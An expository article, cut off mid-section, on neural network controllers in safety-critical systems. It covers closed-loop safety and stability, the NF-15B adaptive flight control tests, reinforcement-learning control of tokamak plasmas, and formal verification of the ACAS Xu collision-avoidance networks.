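# Neural networks as controllers in safety-critical systems: what they offer and how their correctness is shown

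## Feedback control, neural controllers and what it means for a controller to be correct

A neural controller is a neural network whose output is a command to a physical system, such as a steering angle, a motor speed or a dose of insulin. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, dates the first work to the 1960s and a larger wave to the 1980s and 1990s, and attributes the current revival to faster hardware, open-source software, large datasets and deep networks that can take in camera images. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification tool, lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the current uses, and reports a growing demand for proof that such systems are stable and safe.

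That demand comes mainly from safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Everett's examples are autonomous vehicles, passenger aircraft and surgical robots. Before such a machine operates, engineers want to know that its controller is correct, but a controller can only be correct in relation to the machine it steers.

### The feedback loop

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what the system does next. For a car under cruise control, the speed may be enough; for an aircraft, the state includes position, attitude, velocity and rates of turn. A *sensor* measures some or all of the state, usually with noise. The controller turns the measurement into a *command*, such as a throttle setting for the car. The *plant* is the physical system under control, together with its dynamics. The plant and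 controller running together form a *closed loop*, in which each command affects what the controller reads next.

A digital controller reads the sensor, computes a command, and holds that command constant until the next reading. The time between readings, called the *sampling period*, can determine whether a control law works. In *Computer Control*, Wittenmark, Åström and Årzén simulate a computer running a control law for the arm of a disk drive. With a sampling period of 0.3 (in units set by the intended speed of the loop), the arm moves almost as the original continuous-time design predicts, with slightly more overshoot. With a period of 1.4, the same law makes the loop unstable. A different law, which they designed for the longer period, brings the arm to its target in two samples, so slow sampling alone does not explain the instability.

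Feedback can make a system tolerant of changes in the plant, but it can also cause instability and feed sensor noise into the system's motion, according to the *Introduction* on FBSwiki, a companion to a standard textbook.

Three kinds of hand-designed controller recur in work on neural control. A *proportional-derivative* controller adds a correction proportional to the error to one proportional to the error's rate of change, so it responds to where the error is heading as well as to its current size. A *gain-scheduled* controller is a family of simple controllers, each tuned for one operating condition, and a measured quantity such as altitude or Mach number determines which one is used. A *model predictive* controller uses a model of the plant to plan a sequence of commands that minimises a cost function within explicit limits, applies only the first command, and plans again at the next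 sample.

Model predictive control is the control method that engineers most often want to replace with a neural network. It handles limits on states and commands directly, and its industrial uses include chemical processes, power systems, robotics and vehicles (*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, 2026). But the computer must solve an optimisation problem within every sampling period, which may be too much for a small embedded processor.

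### What the network computes

A feedforward network is a chain of layers with no memory between evaluations. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed *activation function* to every entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer usually omits the activation function so that the output can be positive or negative.

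A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is enough to make a controller. Suppose the first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output u is −0.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. For x = 4, the neurons give 4 and 0, so u = −2. For x = −4, they give 0 and 4, so u = 2. The network computes u = −0.5x for every x.

Larger ReLU networks also have piecewise affine outputs, made of flat pieces joined at edges. Model predictive control of a linear plant, with the usual quadratic cost and linear limits, produces a piecewise affine control law too, and Karg and Lucia (2018) proved in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning* that a large enough ReLU network can represent it exactly. Because the number of pieces typically grows exponentially with the size of the problem, engineers working on large problems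 instead train a smaller network that approximates the law.

### Three ways to obtain a neural controller

To build a neural controller by imitation, an engineer records the commands an existing controller gives in many states and trains a network to reproduce them. The network takes little computation to evaluate, so it can replace a slower controller that needs much more. The copy is never perfect, and *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Margellos and Cannon, 2026) points out that small copying errors do not in general guarantee that the closed loop respects its limits or remains stable.

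One remedy is to design the original controller to tolerate the copy's errors. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) fix in advance the largest error ε that the network may make in its command. If a change in the command alters the next state by at most L times as much, an error of ε acts like an outside push on the plant of at most L·ε. They then build a model predictive controller that tolerates pushes of that size by planning against limits slightly stricter than the real ones, and train the network on data dense enough to keep its error below ε. Under those conditions, the original controller's guarantees carry over to the network. The drawback is that stricter limits leave the planner fewer options. The margin between the stricter and real limits can grow with the length of the plan, and in extreme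 cases the planner may find no admissible plan. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

Wang and colleagues instead bound how much worse the network's plan is than the best plan. If the plan always respects the limits and this gap is small enough throughout a region, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target. They estimate part of the bound from sampled starting states, so it may fail for a small fraction of starting states, and they say that this estimate does not by itself establish the closed-loop guarantee.

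**Reinforcement learning in simulation.** With no existing controller to copy, a program runs the network against a simulated plant, scores the resulting motion, and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, trained a small network this way to keep a simulated car on a path. The network took the car's distance from the path and its angle to the path as inputs, and its output was the steering. The cost function added up squared distance, squared angle and squared steering over the drive, plus a penalty for finishing far from the end of the path. It penalizes distance from the path but does not forbid the car to leave a safe corridor, so the researchers proved the safety of the loop separately.

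The weakness of this route is that it depends on the simulator. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) note in *RAPTOR* that such policies break down under small differences between the training environment and the real plant, known as the simulation-to-reality gap. Designers commonly respond by varying the simulated plant at random during training, but a network without memory must then choose commands that would keep the weakest machine in the range from crashing, even when it is flying an agile one. Eschmann and colleagues instead trained 1,000 separate networks, each on its own simulated quadrotor, and then trained one network of 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. This final network has a memory, so it can infer how the craft responds from the last moments of flight, while its weights stay fixed. It flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. The evidence comes from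 a large set of flight tests, and the paper gives no proof about the closed loop.

**Adapting weights during operation.** In the third route, the weights change while the machine runs. A formula called the update law adjusts them using the error between the desired and actual motion. Patil (2026) explains in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* that designers commonly choose this law so that an energy-like quantity, which combines the tracking error with the error in the parameters, can never increase. This can prove that the actual motion stays close to the desired motion, but it doesn't prove that the parameters approach their true values. That depends on whether the motion has been varied enough to reveal them. An aircraft in steady flight may track well but supply little information about how it would respond in a hard turn.

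*Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to a single layer of a deep network, updating that layer online to compensate for failed actuators and disturbances. It proves that the tracking error eventually stays within a bound, assuming that some ideal setting of the layer exists. This assumption is standard in adaptive control, but it is hard to check for an unforeseen fault. Because the weights change during flight, examining them before take-off is not enough, and the guarantee has to cover the update law.

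### Safety, stability and robustness

However the network was produced, someone has to write a *specification*, which states what the system must do or must never do. Specifications are usually built from three properties of the control loop.

*Safety* means that the closed loop never enters a set of forbidden states, from any permitted starting state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls a system safe only if every trajectory also reaches a goal set within a fixed number of steps. The addition is sensible because a controller that keeps a car parked to avoid collisions would otherwise count as safe.

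In the strict sense used in the textbook chapter *Stability*, a control loop is *stable* if its state eventually returns to its operating point after a disturbance. For example, a car on cruise control at 50 miles per hour should return to that speed. FBSwiki gives a looser definition, in which bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. A stable loop can still be unsafe if it passes through a forbidden state on its way back.

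In control engineering, *robustness* means that the loop stays safe or stable when the plant differs from the model, within stated limits. In machine learning, a network is robust if a slight change to its input does not change its output much, or does not change its classification at all. This second kind of robustness is a *network-level property*, which concerns a single evaluation of the network and requires the output to lie in a given set for given inputs. Safety, stability and robustness in the control engineer's sense are *loop-level properties*, which concern how plant and controller behave together over time. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, similarly distinguish specifications for a network alone, which usually concern its outputs, from specifications for a control system, which usually concern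 the states of the plant.

### One network in two loops

A plant with a single state is enough to separate the two levels. Let the state x follow the rule

x' = a·x + u

where x' is the state one sampling period later, u is the command, and a is a fixed number belonging to the plant. The aim is to hold x near zero. If a is greater than 1, the plant drifts away from zero when left alone. The controller is the two-neuron network described earlier, u = −0.5x.

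This network pushes back towards zero, since its command is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. The weights alone are enough to prove this for every x, without using the value of a.

Putting the command into the plant's rule closes the loop and gives x' = (a − 0.5)·x. Each step multiplies the state by a − 0.5, so after k steps the state is (a − 0.5)^k times its starting value. The lecture *Introduction to Stability* plots such sequences for factors of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.1; the first shrinks towards zero, the second stays constant and the third grows. An example specification requires that a state starting between −1 and 1 always stay between −2 and 2. Starting from x = 1, two plants behave as follows.

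| Step | State when a = 1.2 (factor 0.7) | State when a = 1.6 (factor 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.59 |

With a = 1.2 the loop is safe and stable. With a = 1.6 it is neither, because the same network still pushes in the right direction at every step but not hard enough for that plant. A seven-step simulation would not have shown the failure, because the state first crosses the limit at the eighth step.

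The loop is stable exactly when the factor lies between −1 and 1, which means a lies between −0.5 and 1.5. At a = 1.5 the state stays wherever it starts, so the loop meets the safety specification without being stable in the strict sense. A plant with a = −0.7 is stable without a controller, since its state flips sign and shrinks at each step. Adding the network changes the factor to −1.2, so the state still flips sign but now grows at each step, even though the network's command always opposes the error.

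Whether the controller is robust then depends on how well the engineer knows a. If measurements give a = 1.2 ± 0.2, every possible plant lies inside the stable range, so the claim holds for all of them. If the uncertainty is ± 0.4, a could be as high as 1.6, which is outside the stable range, and the claim no longer holds for every possible plant.

The same arithmetic shows why a small copying error proves little. Suppose the network approximates −0.5x with an error of up to 0.1 in each command. With a = 1.2 the state settles within about a third of zero. With a = 1.4 it settles within 1 of zero, and with a = 1.6 no such bound exists. Very close to zero the network may push the wrong way, so it no longer has the property of always pushing back towards zero, yet with a = 1.2 the loop still satisfies its safety specification. In this plant that property is neither sufficient nor necessary for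 safety.

Real loops have no single factor to inspect. Tran and colleagues note that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network alone is NP-complete. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) states that deciding whether a loop is stable is in general NP-hard even when the network has just one neuron, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Tuncali and colleagues accept that one could analyse the network separately and combine the result with assumptions about its surroundings, but they find usable assumptions hard to obtain and prefer to reason about the closed loop directly. However, Everett observes that the network's output in a closed loop influences its next input, so any slack in a bound on the output compounds from step to step.

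Researchers mainly either compute the loop's *reachable set*, which is all the states it can enter from given starting states, or look for a *certificate*, a function or set whose checked properties prove the loop safe or stable. Both methods start from a model of the plant, so someone must still show that the real value of *a* is consistent with that model.

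## Why engineers want neural controllers: an aircraft with simulated damage and a fusion plasma

The number a is constant in the single-state example, but the corresponding quantities in an aircraft can change suddenly when a control surface jams or part of a wing breaks off. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes the loss of a B-1A bomber in 1984. The bomber's wing sweep changed without the matching transfer of fuel, which altered its stability more than its control system could tolerate.

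NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme tried to make a control law adjust itself after such a change. Before the flights, NASA expected the results to prove the performance of online learning networks, at least in a limited part of the aircraft's flight envelope. Fusion researchers, by contrast, turned to neural controllers because their plant has many coupled inputs and every new plasma shape requires a good deal of design work.

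### A jammed tail surface on an F-15

The test aircraft was a heavily modified F-15B with canards, an extra pair of small surfaces ahead of its wings. Its horizontal tail has two movable halves, the *stabilators*. Moving them together pitches the nose up or down, and moving them in opposite directions helps roll the aircraft.

The basic control law used a method called *dynamic inversion*. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that a well-behaved aircraft would produce. The computer also holds a simplified model of the real aircraft,

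rate of change of x = A·x + B·u

where x is the aircraft's motion, u is the set of surface deflections, A describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and B describes how strongly each surface acts on it. The computer solves this equation for the deflections that should give the desired motion. A feedback compensator, which is a proportional-derivative controller with an added term for accumulated past error, then corrects what remains.

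A jammed stabilator makes B wrong. If the left one sticks, a pitch command moves only the right one, which supplies half the expected pitching moment and, being on one side, also rolls the aircraft. Feedback removes some of this error, but its gains suit the healthy aircraft. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that moving the stick forward and back with the left stabilator frozen produced more roll rate than pitch rate.

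NASA's engineers added three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, whose outputs corrected the commands on each axis. They were much simpler than the layered networks described earlier. Each one multiplied its inputs by weights and added up the results. The inputs included the command on its own axis and the commands on the other two. The update law changed each weight w every 0.0125 seconds, according to

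rate of change of w = −G·(e·b + d)

where e is an error signal, b is the input that w multiplies, G sets the speed of learning, and d is a damping term that pulls the weight back towards zero. Suppose the aircraft rolls whenever the pilot commands pitch. In the roll network, the error e and the pitch command b then rise and fall together, so their product keeps the same sign and the weight keeps moving until the network cancels most of the roll. The method needs no information about what has failed.

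Several precautions limited what the networks could do. The weights had fixed limits, and learning stopped whenever the error fell inside a *dead zone*. The engineers set this zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres of a healthy aircraft. The learning software ran on a single research processor, while the redundant flight-critical computers held the limits and safety monitors. According to Bosworth, the only safety disengagements came from very aggressive pilot inputs.

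### Better margins, and a new oscillation

Software simulated the damage by either holding the left stabilator at a fixed angle or changing how the canards responded to the angle of attack. The canard change made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth used flight recordings to estimate how close the pitch loop then came to instability. In the table, the *gain margin* is the drop in gain that would make the loop unstable, and the *phase margin* is the extra lag that would do the same.

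| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, with adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −5.3 dB | −6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | −3.1 dB | −6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB | −4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | −1.7 dB | −5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB | not yet flown | 12.4° | not yet flown |

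At a multiplier of −1.5, a fall of about 18 per cent in loop gain would have destabilised the aircraft without adaptation, compared with about 44 per cent with adaptation. These flight results are the programme's best evidence that adaptation can restore stability.

Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant to calculate the margins, which is a weakness because the weights kept changing in flight, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at −1.5, they changed again. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely, but the margin against too much gain shrank. The update law responds to tracking error and does not measure stability margin, so it would react to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had begun.

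The frozen stabilator gave worse results. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 counted as good handling. On his first flight with the failure and no adaptation, one pilot found the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" and gave precise tracking a 5. Later, he gave the same failure a 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes conclude that the pilots had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, which left the network less to improve.

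With the networks engaged, the pitch response generally improved. In one case the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30 per cent, and the pilot said, "I don't feel the coupling." But the other pilot rated sideways tracking 7 for two of the three stabilator positions. He had run into a *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and sustain the motion he is trying to stop.

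Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem mainly to one weight, which fed roll signals into the pitch axis. It reduced one kind of coupling but distorted the roll response. Their linear model showed that a larger value for one weight in the roll network would have corrected the response, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

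In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a deeper fault in the choice of inputs. One input included the output of the feedback compensator, which the computer calculates from the same error that drives learning. The product of the error and this input, e·b, therefore almost always had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of four or five time steps between the networks and the flight computer added errors that no weight could remove. As the weight grew, the higher gain caused oscillations, which made the weight grow faster.

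Burken and colleagues removed that input, used a single dead zone for each axis, slowed learning during large commands and made unused weights decay. With the stabilator jammed at its trim position, the average rating for precise tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original networks and 3 with the redesigned ones. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more pilot data. In a banking manoeuvre, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesigned networks.

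The original design already came with a mathematical proof, of the energy-like kind described earlier, that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The oscillations are consistent with the proof, because a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft hard to fly. A pilot needs the bound to be small enough, and the proof's assumptions to allow for the delays and the human in the real control loop.

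### Learning before a deadline

The year before those flights began, Su, Bowman and Wyble (2005), at the University of Kent, warned that once a plant controlled by such a system has changed beyond a critical point, no further adaptation can bring it back under control. An adaptive controller therefore has to learn the right response in time. The researchers wanted to establish at the design stage that it would, because monitoring during operation cannot guarantee this.

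They described a learning network in a form that a *model checker* can analyse. A model checker is a program that examines every state a formal model can reach. They represented each neuron as an automaton, a small machine with three locations. The neuron waits in the first location until all its input signals have arrived. It then spends exactly five units of time in the second, computing its weighted sum and activation. In the third, it sends out the result and updates its weights. The neurons run concurrently and are connected by communication channels.

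The example network had two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and it learned exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A separate test automaton entered a location called Fail if the network did not learn the function within 5,000 time units, or if it stopped giving the right answers during later training. The model checker Uppaal showed that the system could never reach Fail. Simulation can reveal a failure but could not have proved that none was possible.

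The result is far from applicable to a flight controller. The deadline was arbitrary, and the model leaves out the system being controlled, so nothing gets worse while the network learns. On the F-15, the aircraft kept moving during adaptation, its motion supplied the training data, and the weights did not reliably settle. A useful proof that learning meets a deadline would have to include the aircraft's dynamics and show that the aircraft stays recoverable throughout learning.

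### Nineteen coils and one network

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma, with the aim of producing energy by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained networks to control the plasma in TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. Each network took magnetic sensor readings and coil currents as input and set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

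The plasma is hard to control because it can be unstable. Stretching it vertically improves confinement but makes it drift up or down faster when left alone. In the most demanding test, the growth rate was 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected displacement would grow about 2.7-fold in 0.7 milliseconds. The controller can send about seven commands in that time.

The conventional solution has several layers. Engineers first calculate the coil currents and voltages that should produce the desired shape. They then design separate feedback controllers for the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current that are designed not to interfere with each other. An outer loop usually controls the shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so a program must reconstruct it from magnetic measurements in real time. The designs use linearised models, and a new target shape can require substantial new work.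 A single neural network replaced these layers during the controlled part of the experiment.

Degrave and colleagues trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. For each objective, such as plasma current or the position of the boundary, a function converted the error into a score between 0 and 1. Another function combined the scores into one reward, giving extra weight to the worst. One of the functions they used for this was the geometric mean. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and raising the lower score increases the geometric mean more than raising the higher one by the same amount. The simulator also stopped a run, with a large penalty, when the plasma or coils crossed specified limits.

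The researchers reproduced measurement noise, delays and power-supply errors in the simulator and varied plasma properties that the controller could not measure. The controller's weights then stayed fixed on the real machine. They consider a shape error within 2 centimetres and a current error within 5 kiloamperes a reasonable aim for most experiments.

| Plasma on TCV | Shape error | Current error |
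|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes in current, shape and position | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Tall plasma, elongation 1.9 | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with beam heating | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several places | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

These are root-mean-square errors over the chosen time windows, so errors at single moments could have been larger. The shape comes from a reconstruction after the experiment, which is typically accurate to about a centimetre. In a further test, the network held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200-millisecond control period.

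A traditional controller created each plasma and handed it to the neural controller at a fixed time. The neural controller had learned to avoid the specified limits, which gave some protection, but Degrave and colleagues say that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", meaning sudden losses of confinement. For a machine that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

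### From TCV to other tokamaks

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to make the 2022 controllers more accurate, reduce their persistent error and shorten training for new tasks. They tested an improved version on TCV.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, applied the method to a larger American tokamak. Their network controlled 18 shaping coils at 4 kHz, also without reconstructing the plasma's shape. The controllers from their second test session kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of the target and the plasma centre within 1 centimetre. The vertical position of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, was off by about 4 centimetres. The researchers attribute the remaining errors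 mostly to differences between the simulator and the real plasma. They usually tested the controller during the last part of a discharge, so a failure would not spoil other groups' experiments.

By 2026 the work had spread further. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites studies of learned magnetic control for the Chinese tokamaks EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, some of it in simulation. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports five successful experiments on a real fusion system with PACMAN, Princeton software that makes split-second control decisions while people set the goals.

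In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) worked only in simulation, on a plasma of the size planned for ITER. Their network adjusts plasma current, heating power and elongation to control the plasma's stored energy and its *safety factor*, which engineers use to judge how near the plasma is to certain instabilities. More current raises the stored energy but lowers the safety factor, while more elongation raises both. Tuning the control loop for one quantity therefore disturbs the other, but a single network can learn to balance them.

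Choi and colleagues then changed the simulated physics without retraining the network and, in a separate test, added a constant error to the stored-energy measurement. They report that control remained robust under the changed physics and that the network responded appropriately to the false reading. An appropriate response here means bringing the *measured* value back to its target, which leaves the true stored energy off target by roughly the size of the sensor error. No feedback controller can correct that without other information.

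### Measured advantages and hoped-for ones

The tokamak experiments are good evidence that one network can handle many coupled inputs and outputs, since it did so repeatedly on real machines. They are weaker evidence that it does so better than a conventional design. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have stabilised the two-plasma configuration too, with much more work. Coupling can also do harm. On the F-15, a crossfeed between axes helped in one flight and upset the aircraft in another.

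Speed is the easiest advantage to confirm. On TCV, a network with 266,280 parameters computed each command within the 50 microseconds available in the control cycle. On DIII-D, the network turned sensor readings into commands every 250 microseconds, whereas current reconstruction programs need 1 to 2 milliseconds per step. Because networks need little computation to run, they are also attractive for compressing a large table of decisions or copying a computationally demanding controller.

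The saving in design effort is plausible, but neither team measured it. Training took one to three days for most TCV controllers and less than 24 hours for each DIII-D controller, and setting up the two-plasma experiment mainly required a new starting state and a new reward. These figures exclude the work of building an accurate simulator, modelling the power supplies and writing the reward. Each DIII-D controller also works for only one wiring arrangement of the coils. In a later talk, also called *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, the TCV team said only that the method "has the potential to reduce the effort" needed for a new shape. On the F-15, much of the hand design shifted to choosing inputs, dead zones and learning rates, and poor choices caused the oscillations.

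Only the F-15 flights measured adaptation during operation, because the weights of the TCV and DIII-D networks do not change after training. The flights showed larger stability margins after one kind of simulated failure and, following a redesign, better handling after another. They could not test the larger hope that more crews would survive real damage, and the pilots' own ability to adapt makes it harder to say how much the network would add.

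### Robustness in tests and robustness by proof

All of these programmes tested robustness by changing the plant. Some tests were demanding. Subbotin and colleagues trained one controller on a plasma with only brief 2-megawatt bursts of beam heating, then used it on a plasma heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts. It kept control, but with larger errors. Another controller ran for 3 seconds, although its training episodes lasted at most 1 second. The F-15 margins came from a few canard settings.

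A proof over a stated range would cover every plant in that range, as the calculation for a = 1.2 ± 0.2 did in the single-state example. Neither the TCV nor the DIII-D experiments included such a proof. Varying the plasma's properties during training samples a range, but it tests only a finite number of combinations, and the average reward can be high even if the controller performs badly on one of them. Degrave and colleagues leave the analysis needed to quantify robustness to future work.

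Subbotin and colleagues argue that the range used in training defines the conditions in which a controller should be robust. A power plant, which would run in only a few conditions, could treat anything outside that range as a failure and switch to machine protection. This is sensible, but the plant must be able to detect that it has left the range. The DIII-D range includes temperatures inside the plasma, and they say such properties are rarely available in real time.

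## Aircraft collision avoidance: why checking the network alone is not enough

Flight tests and plasma experiments sample only some of the conditions a controller will meet. But a few distances, angles and speeds describe an encounter between two aircraft almost completely, so researchers can write down the whole operating range of a collision avoider and try to prove properties of the controller that hold across all of it. Many of them have studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn.

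### A table too large for the aircraft

Airliners carry an older system called TCAS, which extends both flight paths forward in straight lines and applies a large set of rules to choose a climb or descent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and follow its advice. But TCAS raises many needless alerts in crowded airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict the effects of even a small change to its rules.

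Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance by *dynamic programming*. Engineers divide all possible encounters into a grid of states. They set a large penalty for a collision and small penalties for giving, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also estimate how likely each next state is, allowing for random accelerations by the other aircraft and slow reactions by the pilot. The computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision. For each state and each advisory, it averages the penalties of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and stores the result. The lowest result for a state becomes that state's penalty in the calculation one step earlier.

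Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. If flying straight carries a 5 per cent risk of collision and turning carries a 1 per cent risk, the expected penalties are 50 and 20, so the table favours a turn. If the risks are 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, the expected penalties are 5 and 11, so the table favours no advisory. It also favours no advisory once a collision is unavoidable, because an advisory then adds a penalty without reducing the risk. Katz and colleagues show a region where this happens in a simplified example.

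The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ACAS Xu turning table still exceeded 2 gigabytes after engineers thinned it by a factor of about 180, and that a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The prototype's designers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in the table. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size.

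The aircraft under control is called the *ownship* and the other aircraft the *intruder*. Seven inputs describe their encounter: the distance between them, the direction from the ownship to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers picked nine values for the time, combined them with the five possible previous advisories, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and outputs a score for every advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The five advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

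### Ten properties of single evaluations

Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many runs leave gaps between the tested inputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead wrote ten network-level properties and tried to prove them. Each property states what kind of output a network must give for a range of inputs.

A program can check such a property by searching for an input that violates it. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and an inactive neuron outputs zero. Once the program has fixed the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, and the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can search it for a violating input. The full search is long because 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of states.

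This is the NP-complete problem from the first section. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer by running the network on it, but a method that always found an answer in polynomial time would also solve a long list of other hard problems. Katz and colleagues argued this by turning one of them, a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, into a network. Each clause of the puzzle joins three statements with "or", and the task is to make every variable true or false so that all the clauses hold. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause whose three statements have the values q1, q2 and q3, one ReLU neuron is enough to compute

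y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one statement is true and 0 if none is. "Not x" becomes 1 − x. The values of y for n clauses add up to n only if every clause holds. A program that could always tell quickly whether the network can output n could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. *Reluplex* gives a formula for this purpose, but it allows 0.5. A simple fix is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0, which, for x from 0 to 1, holds only at 0 and 1.

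NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to check. The Reluplex algorithm treats the values before and after each ReLU as two separate variables and at first allows them to be inconsistent. It then fixes the mismatches one by one. It splits the search into an active and an inactive case for a neuron only after that neuron has needed five fixes. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, the remaining ones could each be in only one state.

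| Property, in brief | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| An intruder straight ahead and approaching always leads to a turn | 42 | Held |
| An intruder straight ahead, flying away but more slowly than the ownship, always leads to a turn | 42 | Held |
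| A near intruder approaching from the left leads to a strong right turn | 1 | Held |
| A far intruder leads to clear of conflict (two properties) | 1 each | Held |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Failed |
| A near intruder leads to a strong left turn even after a weak right one | 1 | Held |

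The 41 proofs for the first property took about 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The other failure was a real error in which the network contradicted the table. Simulations had already suggested this error, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. They also caution that their program used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so its results fall slightly short of a strict guarantee.

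None of the successful proofs shows that the aircraft miss each other. For example, one property covers an intruder approaching from straight ahead, between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The two close at roughly 1,940 feet per second at least, so they are within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship about 12 feet sideways, so aircraft at the same altitude still nearly collide, even though the property holds for all 42 networks.

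As a next step, Katz and colleagues proposed combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to verify that the advisories prevent collisions.

### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the loop-level property. It requires that aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system acts, never reach a *near mid-air collision*. This means a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no time left before they lose vertical separation.

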